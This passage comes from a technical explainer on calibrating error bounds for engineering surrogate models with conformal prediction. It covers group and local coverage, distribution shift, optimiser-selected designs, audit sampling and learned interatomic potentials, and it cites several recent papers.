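If she needs the stress to within 12 MPa, the width rule accepts every design. Out of 1,000 designs, the error is too large for about 18 of the 900 ordinary ones and 32 of the 100 near-buckling ones. The share with excessive errors rises if she then picks the lightest brackets, because slender arms are light. If the 50 lightest are all near buckling, about 16 of them have errors above 12 MPa. A bound on the error rate among accepted cases has the same weakness, since it also averages over all of those cases.

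If error bounds have average coverage of 1 − α, a group that makes up a share w of all designs can have a miss rate as high as α/w. With α = 0.05, that is 50% for a tenth of the designs and 100% for a twentieth. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) describe a doctor whose blood pressure forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but could still be wrong for every patient under 25.

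The engineer can check for this in the calibration runs she already has. Nine of the 199 designs have errors above 12 MPa. At the rates above, about six of those nine would be among the 20 or so near-buckling designs, compared with about one if the large errors were spread randomly. The check needs no new solver runs, but she has to think to look at buckling.

### Misses that gather in one part of a field

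A band around a whole field can also miss points that are concentrated in one region. Suppose the engineer calibrates a band to cover 95% of the 10,000 points on a bracket. It may miss 500 points, which could include all 200 points at the inner corner where the stress peaks. Stent and Boullé set no condition on where the missed points lie. Their score is a percentile of the scaled errors, so when the band must cover 95% of the points, the largest 5% of those errors don't affect it, however large they are.

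An error band can have 95% coverage and still never contain the true value at a shock, the thin front across which pressure jumps in a fast flow. Suppose the shock covers 5% of the cells in every flow, and its position varies so that each cell lies inside it in 5% of flows. A band that contains the true value everywhere except at the shock then covers 95% of the cells in every flow. It also covers each cell in 95% of flows, which is what the cell-by-cell intervals of Gopakumar and colleagues are meant to achieve.

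In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) name wheels, sharp edges, the underbody and the wake as places where a surrogate with a low average error may still fail. They compared three ways of calibrating pressure and friction on car surfaces. The baseline used one constant width for each quantity. Pooling the scaled errors from all points of all cars gave the narrowest intervals, but 90% coverage of the pooled points, like cell-by-cell coverage, can hide a few cars with far lower coverage. Giving each car a single score, the 90th percentile of its own scaled errors, produced wider intervals that were more reliable for individual cars, though they can still miss the true values on a tenth of each car's surface.

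An engineer who cares about one corner can calibrate the error bound for that corner alone, using the largest scaled error inside it as the score, or calibrate the peak stress directly. The largest-error band of Wang and colleagues covers every point at once. They chose this goal because exact conditional coverage cannot be achieved. Their guarantee is still an average over flows, so the band could fail on most flows with a strong shock.

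### Measured gaps

Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, measured a coverage gap close to the one in the bracket example. The model uses a steel's composition and heat treatment to predict the stress it can survive over many load cycles. The reference values come from laboratory tests rather than a solver, but the calibration works the same way. Boruah split the 437 steels at random 50 times and aimed for 90% coverage. A constant-width interval covered 91.8% of test steels overall. When the steels were divided into quarters by predicted strength, it covered 97% to 98% in each of the three weaker quarters but 75.8% in the strongest.

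The model's errors were more scattered for the strongest steels, with a standard deviation of 41 MPa compared with 16 MPa for the rest, but they were not consistently too high or too low. For these steels, a Gaussian process had the narrowest intervals and the lowest coverage (73.9%) of the five methods compared, so a rule based on interval width would have accepted many of its worst predictions.

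Calibration can lower coverage where it is already poor. In *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome. They tested collisions between a quark and an antiquark that produce a Z boson and one or two gluons. The uncalibrated intervals were too wide for the common low-energy collisions and too narrow for the rare high-energy ones. Conformal prediction shrank all the intervals, which gave the right 68% coverage overall but lowered coverage further at high energies. With two gluons, the intervals from quantile regression contained the true amplitude for less than 20% of high-energy collisions even before this correction.

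### Why no method can cover every input

The obvious wish is for 95% coverage at each design separately. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can promise this without assumptions about the problem. Barber and colleagues restate the result with X for the new design, Y for the solver's value and C(x) for the interval at design x. Suppose a method guarantees

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

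for every probability distribution of designs and solver values, and for almost every x. Then, whatever the actual distribution is,

expected length of C(x) = ∞

at almost every x. The exceptions are designs that have a positive probability of their own, such as parts from a short catalogue, which can recur in the calibration set.

The proof compares the engineer's world with a second one that her data cannot rule out. Suppose her method usually returns a finite interval for a certain bracket, such as 219 to 243 MPa. The second world differs only in a tiny range of dimensions around this bracket, containing one design in a million, where the solver returns 10,000 MPa. Her 1,199 runs have only about a 0.1% chance of including such a design, so she almost always has the same data in both worlds and computes the same interval.

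The guarantee must also hold in the second world, so the interval there must contain 10,000 MPa with a probability of at least 95%. In the first world it must then contain 10,000 MPa with a probability of at least 94.9%, and shrinking the range brings this bound as close to 95% as we like. The same argument works for any other stress, so the interval must contain each possible value with a probability of at least 95%, which makes its expected length infinite.

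Real stresses do not jump to 10,000 MPa for one design in a million. An engineer who can state how fast the stress may change with the dimensions can rule out such jumps, and Barber and colleagues cite methods that assume smoothness and approach conditional coverage as the data grow. She would trust that assumption least near buckling, where the stress can multiply within a narrow range of thickness.

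### Coverage for every large group

Barber and colleagues then ask for less. Instead of covering each single design, the method must cover every group G that contains at least a share δ of all designs:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α for every G with P(X ∈ G) ≥ δ

One way to get this guarantee is to run ordinary conformal prediction with αδ in place of α. Even if every miss falls in one group, the miss rate in that group is at most αδ/δ = α. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the engineer needs 99.5% marginal coverage. With 199 calibration runs, her bound is then the largest calibration error. If that error is 40 MPa and her predicted stresses are spread as in the earlier cost example, the limit rule sends 60% of designs to the solver instead of 20%.

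Their main theorem says that no method can do much better. The average length must be at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ)

where L(·) is the shortest average length that achieves a given marginal coverage when the distribution is known. Setting c = 1 gives the length of an ideal interval at the stricter level. Smaller values allow for a method that returns an empty interval for a few cases at random, which can lower the average length but is no help to an engineer.

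She may get useful intervals if she limits the groups to a collection fixed in advance. For a new design, the method of Barber and colleagues computes a bound from the ranked scores in each sufficiently large group that contains the design, then uses the largest bound. The width depends on the collection's *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. The intervals are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is well below δn/log²(n), where n is the number of calibration cases. For 199 runs and δ = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.7. The collection of all balls in five-dimensional space has a VC dimension of 6, so her calibration set is far too small for it.

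### A separate bound for each group

The simplest collection of groups is a few that do not overlap. The engineer sorts her calibration designs into near-buckling and ordinary ones, using only their dimensions, and ranks the scores in each group separately. Statisticians call this *Mondrian conformal prediction*. The 95% guarantee then holds within each group.

The minimum of 19 runs for a 95% bound now applies to each group. With 20 near-buckling designs the rank is ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, so the bound is the largest of the 20 errors, 40 MPa in the example. The true coverage of this bound averages 95.2% but varies widely between calibration sets, and one set in twenty gives less than 86%. The number of near-buckling designs also varies, and more than a third of calibration sets of 199 would contain fewer than 19 of them. In those cases she would have no finite bound and would send the whole group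 to the solver.

Separate bounds need not increase the number of designs she defers to the solver. The ordinary designs no longer share a bound with the difficult ones, so their bound might fall from 12 to 8 MPa. If predicted stresses have the same distribution in both groups, the limit rule defers 13% of the ordinary designs and 60% of the near-buckling ones, or 18% in total, compared with 20% under the single bound. Sending every near-buckling design to the solver would bring the total to only 22%, and she would not have to trust a bound based on 20 errors.

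If she wants a better bound, she can draw extra designs from only the near-buckling group, because exchangeability only has to hold within each group. Another 59 solver runs would take about two and a half days and let her set the bound at the fourth-largest of 79 errors.

Boruah compared separate bounds with other remedies. The widths are the full lengths of the intervals in MPa.

| Method | Coverage, three weaker quarters | Coverage, strongest quarter | Mean width | Width, strongest quarter |
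|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 96.6–97.9% | 75.8% | 98 | 98 |
| Calibrated quantile regression | 90.8–98.8% | 81.6% | 200 | 342 |
| Scaled by predicted error | 90.1–94.0% | 87.2% | 95 | 170 |
| Separate bound per quarter | 91.7–93.9% | 93.5% | 107 | 201 |

With about 22 calibration steels in each quarter, the separate bounds had to use the second-largest of the 22 scores, which explains part of their extra width. The scaled bound was narrower on average than the constant one and closed most of the gap. The model that predicts the errors must not learn from the surrogate's errors on its own training data, so Boruah used cross-validation, predicting each steel with a model that had not trained on it. Quantile regression did poorly because calibration adds the same correction to every interval, and the quarter with the worst quantile estimates raises it for all the others.

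For a gate, the interval width in each quarter of the steels matters more than the mean width. With a tolerance of 50 MPa, a gate using the constant bound of ±49 MPa would accept every steel, including the strongest ones, where a quarter of the intervals miss the true value. Separate bounds are about ±37 MPa for the weaker steels and ±100 MPa for the strongest, so the gate would accept the weaker steels and send the strongest to the laboratory.

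### Bounds that change gradually

Error bounds set separately for each group jump at the group's boundary, so a bracket just inside the near-buckling group gets ±40 MPa while an almost identical one just outside gets ±8 MPa. *Localised* methods avoid the jump by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new design. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) describes a method by Hore and Barber that centres the weights on a random point near the design. This method guarantees coverage only on average over the neighbourhood of that point, not for the design itself.

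Finding enough neighbours is difficult. If the engineer's designs have five dimensions and fill their range evenly, a neighbourhood half as wide as the range in each dimension holds 1/32 of them, or about 6 of her 199 runs. To include 19 runs, it must span more than 60% of the range in every dimension, so it is barely local. *Locally Adaptive Conformal Inference for Operator Models* (Harris and Liu, 2025) extends the local approach to surrogates that predict whole functions, and uses the data to put an upper limit on the coverage gap.

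Dubey and colleagues get around the shortage by making new runs where they need them. Their method, FALCON (short for field-adapted local conformal prediction), starts from a trained surrogate that also predicts its own uncertainty σ(x). It has four steps:

1. Place ten windows at even intervals along the *invariant mass*, a measure of the collision's energy.
2. Compute 100 new amplitudes in each window and rank the surrogate's scaled errors there, which gives a local multiplier.
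3. Draw straight lines between the window centres, so that every collision has a multiplier.
4. Divide the scores of 5,000 ordinary calibration cases by these multipliers and rank them as usual.

The last step restores the marginal guarantee because the multipliers are fixed before the ordinary calibration cases are used, so they can be treated like any other σ(x). With one gluon, coverage stayed close to the 68% target across the energy range until test cases became too scarce to measure it well. With two gluons, it exceeded the target by less than 10 percentage points over most of the range. Local coverage was unsteady with ten new amplitudes per window, and using more than 100 brought no further improvement.

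FALCON needed 1,000 extra runs for a single axis. Those runs are quick for the simple amplitudes in these tests, but would take the engineer 42 days. Covering more axes multiplies the number of windows and does not always help. When Dubey and colleagues placed windows by both mass and collision angle, the results were worse, because the surrogate already handled the angle well. The engineer would likewise do better with a few windows along slenderness than with a grid over all the dimensions in her problem.

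### Guarantees for reweighted populations

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) guarantee coverage under a chosen family of reweightings, as Lee and Ren explain. The user picks functions f of the input, and the method makes the interval satisfy

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] ≥ 0

for every f in the family, where 1{…} equals 1 when the interval contains the solver's value and 0 otherwise. A function that is never negative acts as a weight. If f is always 1, this is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for near-buckling designs and 0 for the rest, it is coverage within that group, and the groups may overlap. If f is the slenderness of the arm, it is coverage in a population where a bracket twice as slender is counted twice as often.

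The method fits a quantile regression to the scores, so the bound varies with the chosen functions. Its finite-sample guarantee covers weighted sums of a limited number of functions, and the guarantees for richer families are only approximate. The method does not solve the shortage of calibration runs, because a function that marks out a group needs as many runs in that group as a separate bound would.

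Lee and Ren propose a different target. They treat the miss rate as a function of the input and, in the main version of their method, bound its root mean square rather than its average. In the bracket example the average miss rate is 5%, but the root mean square is

√(0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.32²) = 10%

Requiring a root mean square miss rate of at most 5% would force wider intervals near buckling. It would also limit regions with a miss rate of 32% or more to (5/32)², or 2.4%, of designs, whereas an average miss rate of 5% allows up to 16%.

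The miss rates must be averaged over neighbourhoods or some other chosen family for this to be practical. The solver always returns the same stress for a given bracket, so once the engineer has fixed her bound, it either contains that stress or does not. The miss rate at a single design is therefore 0 or 1, and a root mean square of 5% would mean that the bound missed on only 0.25% of designs. With suitable averaging, Lee and Ren prove their guarantee for finite samples without assumptions about the distribution. In their experiments, the intervals were about as wide as ordinary conformal intervals when the ordinary ones already had good conditional coverage.

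### Regions that nobody named

All of these remedies protect the groups, windows or functions that someone has chosen. The engineer named buckling because she knows mechanics. She must also be able to tell which group a design belongs to before she runs the solver. Grouping by the surrogate's prediction, as Boruah did, can fail for the designs that matter most. If the surrogate never learned that slender arms buckle, it may predict an ordinary 150 MPa for them, and they are then grouped with the easy designs.

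She also has to choose the groups, like the score, before she looks at the calibration errors. Boruah used cross-validated predictions on the training data to set the boundaries between quarters. The engineer can likewise cross-validate on her 1,000 training runs and look for features shared by the designs with the largest errors. A fault that affects 1% of designs would appear in about ten of those runs. It would appear in about two of her 199 calibration runs, and 14% of calibration sets that size would not contain it at all.

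This kind of search can also help improve the surrogate. Bahl (2026), in *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes*, describes finding the regions where an amplitude surrogate is less accurate and then improving its precision there.

Dubey and colleagues tested what happens when a failure falls between the windows. They added noise to the training amplitudes, with a spike at 200 GeV, between windows centred at 132 and 247 GeV. At the spike, constant-width intervals covered about 27% instead of 68%, whether the spike was broad or narrow. FALCON's coverage there stayed at 68% when the spike was broad enough to reach the neighbouring windows, but fell to about 40% when it was narrower. Every conformal method kept the right marginal coverage throughout, so a check of overall coverage would not have revealed the undercoverage at the spike.

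Calibrating each group separately leaves similar gaps. With 95% coverage guaranteed among the ordinary brackets, which are 90% of all designs, an unnamed fault that affects up to 4.5% of all designs could still make every interval in its region miss. The only way to protect groups without naming them is to use a stricter α for every design. Protecting every group that makes up a tenth of the engineer's designs this way defers 60% of her designs to the solver, and protecting every group as small as 1% would take at least 1,999 calibration runs. Even then, the guarantee covers only the kinds of design that she drew her calibration set from.

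## Cases unlike the calibration data

The engineer's ±12 MPa bound comes from 199 brackets that she drew at random from one range of dimensions. If she starts screening brackets outside that range, the new designs and the calibration designs are not exchangeable, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds. She would get no warning of this, because every new prediction would still come with a bound of ±12 MPa.

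### How new cases come to differ

A customer may ask for thinner arms than any she calibrated on. *From Theory to Application* (2025) tested three neural operators on this kind of change, using inputs increasingly far from the training distribution. For Poisson's equation, average errors were 13% to 34% after a moderate change and above 100% after a larger one. For a stretched rubber-like solid, the larger change gave errors above 50%.

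Calibrated error bounds can also cover fewer cases than intended when data come from a new source. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, rebuilt a published model that predicts droplet size in microfluidic chips, which have hair-thin channels. The model's 90% intervals contained 91% of the held-out measurements from the original data table, but only 55% of measurements from other papers.

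Sometimes the solver's answers change even though the inputs resemble the calibration data. If a colleague updates the solver or corrects the assumed load, the same bracket gets a different stress, and checking its dimensions can't reveal the change.

### Designs chosen by an optimiser

An optimiser proposes a design, reads the surrogate's prediction, adjusts the design and repeats. Some of the designs it ends up at have good predictions only because the surrogate is wrong about them. Suppose 1,000 candidate brackets all have a solver stress of 250 MPa, and the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution with 95% of them within 12 MPa. The lowest predicted stress will then be about 230 MPa on average. Its interval, 218 to 242 MPa, does not contain the solver's value, even though all 1,000 candidates may come from the calibrated range.

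The search may also leave that range. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,405 wing sections from optimisation runs and measured how far each was from its nearest neighbours in a training set. The distance was greater for 99.6% of them than for 99% of the training shapes.

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *surrogate exploitation* for a search that pushes designs beyond the region where the surrogate is valid. All its optimisers found car shapes with very low predicted drag, but the shapes had an unrealistic, drooping rear.

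*Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) tested a surrogate on wing sections. Its average error on held-out shapes was about 1 drag count (0.0001 in the drag coefficient). From one starting shape, the optimiser found designs with an average predicted saving of 92.9 counts, but the solver gave 65.4. When the optimiser used the upper end of the surrogate's uncertainty interval instead of the prediction, the predicted saving was 91.6 counts and the solver gave 87.5. The benefit was smaller from the other two starting shapes.

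Optimisers that follow the surrogate's gradient can do much worse. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, searched for a porous material that would produce a given pressure field. Plain gradient descent from a random start left a relative error of 0.876, compared with 0.023 when they restricted the search to materials resembling the training data.

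A surrogate can still rank optimised designs correctly. In *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (2026), the surrogate and solver agreed in 116 of 120 comparisons on whether an optimised edit beat a random one. The engineer can therefore search with the surrogate, but she should run the solver on the design it ranks best, even if the gate accepts the surrogate's prediction. The run takes an hour, and its result replaces the error bound she can trust least.

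### Whether the uncertainty estimate rises

A constant bound is the same for unfamiliar designs as for familiar ones. With a scaled bound q × σ(x), the gate defers unfamiliar designs to the solver only if σ(x) is larger for them.

Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, trained neural operators on heat flow with diffusivities between 1 and 5 and tested them on diffusivities between 7 and 8. Most methods, including dropout and the Laplace approximation, gave narrow uncertainty bands around wrong predictions. An ensemble of ten networks gave a band that contained the solution. On a measure of how well uncertainty tracks error, where 0 is best and 1 is about as good as random, the ensemble scored 0.05 and the others about 0.8.

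The members of an ensemble may agree on a wrong answer, since they share their training data and usually their design. *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026) points out that ensemble disagreement does not in itself measure distance from the training data. In some applications, the two correlate well. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) applied a five-network ensemble to two fusion reactors, Alcator C-Mod and SPARC, and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between disagreement and distance.

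*Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) found that ensembles' estimates of overall error were consistent across training sets, but their estimates for single inputs varied substantially. Two equally good ensembles could therefore send different brackets to the numerical solver.

Even when the spread rises in the right places, it may not rise enough. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a 95% coverage target. Each method was tested on a random split, on cases skewed towards one end of the range, and on a hard shift, which was a step beyond the training range in five datasets and a new operating regime in two. The table gives average coverage for five of the methods, with the interval width as a share of the quantity's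 full range.

| Method | Random split | Skewed cases | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal, quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Ensemble of five networks, uncalibrated | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Dropout, uncalibrated | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |

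Under the hard shift, the median rank correlation between the ensemble's width and its error was still 0.65. A larger multiplier might have restored the ensemble's coverage, but finding it would take solver runs in the new region. The Gaussian process covered the most because its intervals grew to two thirds of the whole range, and how fast they grew depended on the choice of kernel. Choosing the kernel on the old data raised the uncalibrated Gaussian process's coverage from 8% to 48% on one dataset and lowered it from 100% to 80% on another.

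The engineer can add a cruder rule that sends the solver every bracket with a dimension outside the calibrated range. Some of these will be designs the surrogate would have predicted well. *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026) found that all the large errors came from extrapolation, but that many inputs outside the training data had small errors. The rule also fails when the correct answers change but the inputs stay within the calibrated range. In Lawal and colleagues' data from a street air-quality sensor, at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range on any input, yet winter coverage was between 71% and 92%.

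### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the new designs come from the same range in different proportions, the engineer may not need new solver runs. *Weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, counts each calibration case according to how common designs like it are among the new ones. The weight is a ratio of densities:

w(x) = (density of new designs at x) / (density of calibration designs at x)

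The bound for a new design x is the smallest calibration score s for which

(total weight of calibration cases with scores up to s) / (total weight of all calibration cases + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α

With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank rule. If no calibration score satisfies the inequality, the interval is infinite, so a gate defers the case.

Suppose half of the engineer's next batch has slender arms close to buckling, compared with a tenth of her calibration designs. At the coverage rates from the earlier example, 98% for ordinary designs and 68% for near-buckling ones, her 12 MPa bound would cover only 83% of the batch. Each near-buckling calibration design gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each ordinary one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The 20 near-buckling designs then have a total weight of 100, and the 179 ordinary ones have a total of 99.4.

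For a new near-buckling design, w(x) = 5 brings the total weight to 204.4, and 5% of that is 10.2. The new design's own weight accounts for 5 of the 10.2, so only one near-buckling calibration design can lie above the bound. The bound is therefore the second-largest error, say 34 MPa, and it is the same for ordinary designs. If the predicted stresses are distributed as before, the limit rule now defers 53% of designs instead of 20%. Separate bounds for the two groups, ±8 and ±40 MPa, would defer only about 37%. They also need no reweighting, because they hold within each group whatever the mixture. Weighting is more useful when the population changes gradually and has no clear groups.

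Weighting reduces the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, the 199 runs have an effective sample size of about 72.

*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the method's strong assumptions: the relation between inputs and answers must stay the same, new designs may occur only where calibration designs could have occurred, and the user must know the density ratio. In practice, users estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no solver runs. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, warn that coverage can fall well below the target when the ratio is estimated or has no upper limit. They cap the weights and raise the target coverage slightly, by an amount they estimate from the data.

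Lawal and colleagues found that the weighted method mostly worked as a cautious gate should. On the skewed cases, it covered 95% of those it answered. Under the hard shift, it declined 85% of cases on average, and 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation. But on one of those five, which involved predicting the strength of concrete older than any in training, it answered 3% of cases and covered only 67% of them. Small samples, rather than poor estimates of the ratio, caused most of the refusals on the skewed cases, since the method declined 28% with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

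Inputs proposed by an optimiser break another assumption because they depend on the surrogate, and therefore on the training data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends the weighted method to this case for any regression model.

Designs with no counterpart in the calibration set require new solver runs. The guarantee depends on the calibration cases resembling the new ones, even if the training cases do not. Gopakumar and colleagues tested a network on a physical setting absent from its training data and obtained the right coverage by calibrating on runs from that setting. The bounds may be wide, but retraining can tighten them. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) describes a gate that detected an unfamiliar type of car. After the developers added solver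 runs for that type and retrained the model, the predicted drag of the optimised car was within 2.3% of the solver's value.

The surrogate can also shorten the solver runs. Lei and colleagues started the solver from the surrogate's flow field instead of a uniform flow, which made the median run 5.8 times as fast. The solver runs until it passes its convergence test, so a poor starting guess lengthens the run but doesn't change the stopping standard.

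### Adjusting the bound as answers come in

Another approach drops the assumption of a fixed population and corrects α after each case. Gibbs and Candès proposed the method in 2021. If α is the target miss rate and αₜ the value used for case t, the next value is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the solver's value and 0 if it did not, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so one miss in 20 keeps it steady. Starting at 0.05, two misses in a row move the engineer's bound from the 190th to the 194th of her 199 scores. After five in a row, no finite bound remains and she defers everything until αₜ recovers.

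The long-run miss rate approaches α whatever the order of the cases, even if someone chose them to cause misses. But with η = 0.01, the guarantee still allows a gap of nearly 10 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1 point after 10,000. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so overly wide intervals in June can offset a run of wrong answers in March.

A larger difficulty for a gate is that the update needs missₜ for every case, but the engineer knows it only for the brackets she sent to the solver. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assume the true answer always arrives. Some newer methods need the answer only when it falls inside the interval, but that doesn't fit a gate. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) comes closer. Its update handles answers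 that arrive only with some probability at each step, a condition an engineer can meet by sending some accepted cases to the solver at random.

### Auditing accepted cases

Without such audits, the engineer gets solver answers only for deferred designs, which are a biased sample. The width rule defers designs with a large σ(x), including some where σ(x) is too high and the scaled error is therefore small. It accepts designs where σ(x) is too low, so she never learns their large scaled errors. Ranking only the deferred scores therefore tends to give a multiplier q that is too small. The limit rule defers only brackets with a predicted stress near 250 MPa, so a slender arm that is about to buckle never reaches the solver if its predicted stress is 150 MPa.

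*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) likewise notes that adding labels selected by a model's own rankings to the calibration set does not preserve the conformal guarantee, whereas a separate random sample does. The engineer's simplest remedy is to run the solver on a random 2% of all incoming designs, regardless of the gate's decision. From 10,000 designs, this gives 200 new calibration cases. At a 20% deferral rate, about 40 of them would have gone to the solver anyway, so the random sample adds about 160 hours to the 2,000 she already spends on deferrals. She must keep these runs out of the training data.

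She may prefer to audit doubtful designs more often. This is valid if she sets the audit probability in advance, records it, and divides by it afterwards. Suppose the gate has accepted 8,000 designs:

| Accepted designs | Number | Audit probability | Audits | Bad designs found | Weight | Estimated bad designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) near the threshold | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
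| All others | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The weighted estimate is 180 bad designs out of 8,000, or 2.3%. Without weights it would be 5 out of 160, or 3.1%, because the audits oversample the doubtful group. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) explains that the weights correct for this selection on average because the audit decision uses only information available before the answer. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) stresses that every kind of input needs some chance of an audit. If the second group had no chance of being audited, no weight could recover its 100 bad designs.

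Weighted estimates are noisy when some probabilities are small. The one bad design in the second group accounts for more than half the total, and a second bad design there would raise the estimate to 3.5%. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a content-screening system that escalates doubtful items for review, estimates the system's miss rate this way and clips extreme weights, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. The developers choose each threshold on one month's data and keep it fixed for the next month, so that the cases used to set the threshold are not also used to test it.

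Finding no bad designs doesn't rule out a low bad rate. If designs are audited at a single rate and n audits find no bad design, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the bad rate is about 3/n. With 160 clean audits, the engineer can claim a bad rate below 1.9%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean audits.

The bound also applies only to the average error rate over the audited period. If a customer adds 100 designs of a new type and the surrogate is wrong on every one, a random audit of 2% of designs has a 13% chance of checking none of them. The audit rate should therefore be much higher for a while after any known change.

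### Learned forces between atoms

Calling the solver on demand is most established in molecular dynamics, where a program computes the force on every atom in a material, moves the atoms a tiny step and repeats. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces, but its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. A *learned interatomic potential* is a surrogate for DFT. During a simulation, the atoms can reach arrangements missing from the potential's training data, sometimes because of the potential's own errors. When an uncertainty estimate passes a threshold, the program runs DFT on that arrangement and adds the result to the training data.

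The usual uncertainty estimate is the disagreement within a committee of potentials, with a threshold chosen by trial. Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, calibrate the threshold instead, for screening a pool of molecules with a fixed potential. They train a small network to predict the potential's error from the positions and types of the atoms. They then apply conformal risk control to the error that remains in the accepted arrangements. For each calibration molecule, the loss is the total error over its accepted arrangements, capped at B. The threshold is the loosest one for which

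(sum of the losses of n calibration molecules + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α × (average loss with no DFT)

The average loss on the right comes from the molecules used to train the error predictor. The remaining error exceeded the target in about 52% of calibration draws without the added B. Adding B lowered this to 0.9% even with only ten calibration molecules, but required more DFT runs.

Ryu and colleagues tested eight combinations of dataset and potential. With α = 0.30, which allows about 30% of the error to remain, their gate sent 57.8% of arrangements to DFT. Under the same guarantee, gating by committee disagreement sent 61.9% and random selection sent 71.6%. A perfect ranking of the errors would have sent 54.4%. The error was spread over many arrangements rather than concentrated in a few, so no gate could avoid many DFT runs at this target. Counting DFT runs alone, a 57.8% deferral rate limits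 the speed-up to a factor of 1.7.

Committees did worst where the user's version of DFT differed from the one used to generate the potentials' training data. In those cases all three potentials were wrong in the same direction, so they agreed despite the error. On one such dataset, the committees achieved 14% to 27% of the possible improvement over random selection, while the new predictor achieved 82% to 89%. Where the versions matched, a committee trained on known errors did slightly better than the new predictor. Users know in advance whether the versions match, so they can choose the score accordingly.

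Replacing only some of the potential's energies with DFT can also harm a decision that compares them. The potential's errors for different shapes of one molecule tend to share a sign, so they cancel when a chemist subtracts one energy from another, and replacing only one of the two energies can remove that cancellation. At α = 0.30, the gate reduced the average error in these differences by at least 36% in every combination, but on one dataset it picked the lowest-energy shape less often than the potential alone did. A user who needs the lowest-energy shape can instead use the same method to calibrate on the rate of wrong picks.

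Ryu and colleagues treat each molecule as one calibration case because its arrangements resemble one another. Lawal and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring such groups in aircraft engine data. When they put readings from the same engine in both the training and the calibration set, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. Successive snapshots of a simulation are even more alike, so 200 snapshots from one run count as far fewer than 200 cases when the next run is of a different material.

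The calibrated threshold applies only to molecules from the same population and to the potential as it was during calibration. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) found that a learned difficulty scale made coverage more even across atomic environments represented in the training data, but not on environments left out of it. Retraining on each new DFT result also changes the errors that the threshold was meant to control. The DFT results collected this way are a biased sample because they come from the deferred cases. Running DFT on randomly chosen snapshots gives a fair check on the simulation they come from, even if the snapshots are similar to one another. If 300 random snapshots from the steps since the last retraining include no force error above the tolerance, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of those steps have such an error.

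## Surrogates inside a running simulation

Most of the surrogates discussed so far answer separate queries, but many simulations advance through time in small steps. If a surrogate replaces all or part of each step, its output becomes its next input. Modellers call a series of these predictions a *rollout*. An error bound calibrated on single steps does not hold for a rollout.

### Why a bound on one step does not cover a run

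Suppose the engineer wants to follow the temperature of a bracket during welding over 1,000 time steps. She trains a surrogate to predict the temperature field one step ahead. For calibration, she picks one step at random from each of 199 solver runs. She gives the surrogate the solver's field at that step and compares its prediction with the solver's next field. The 190th smallest of the 199 errors is 0.5 °C.

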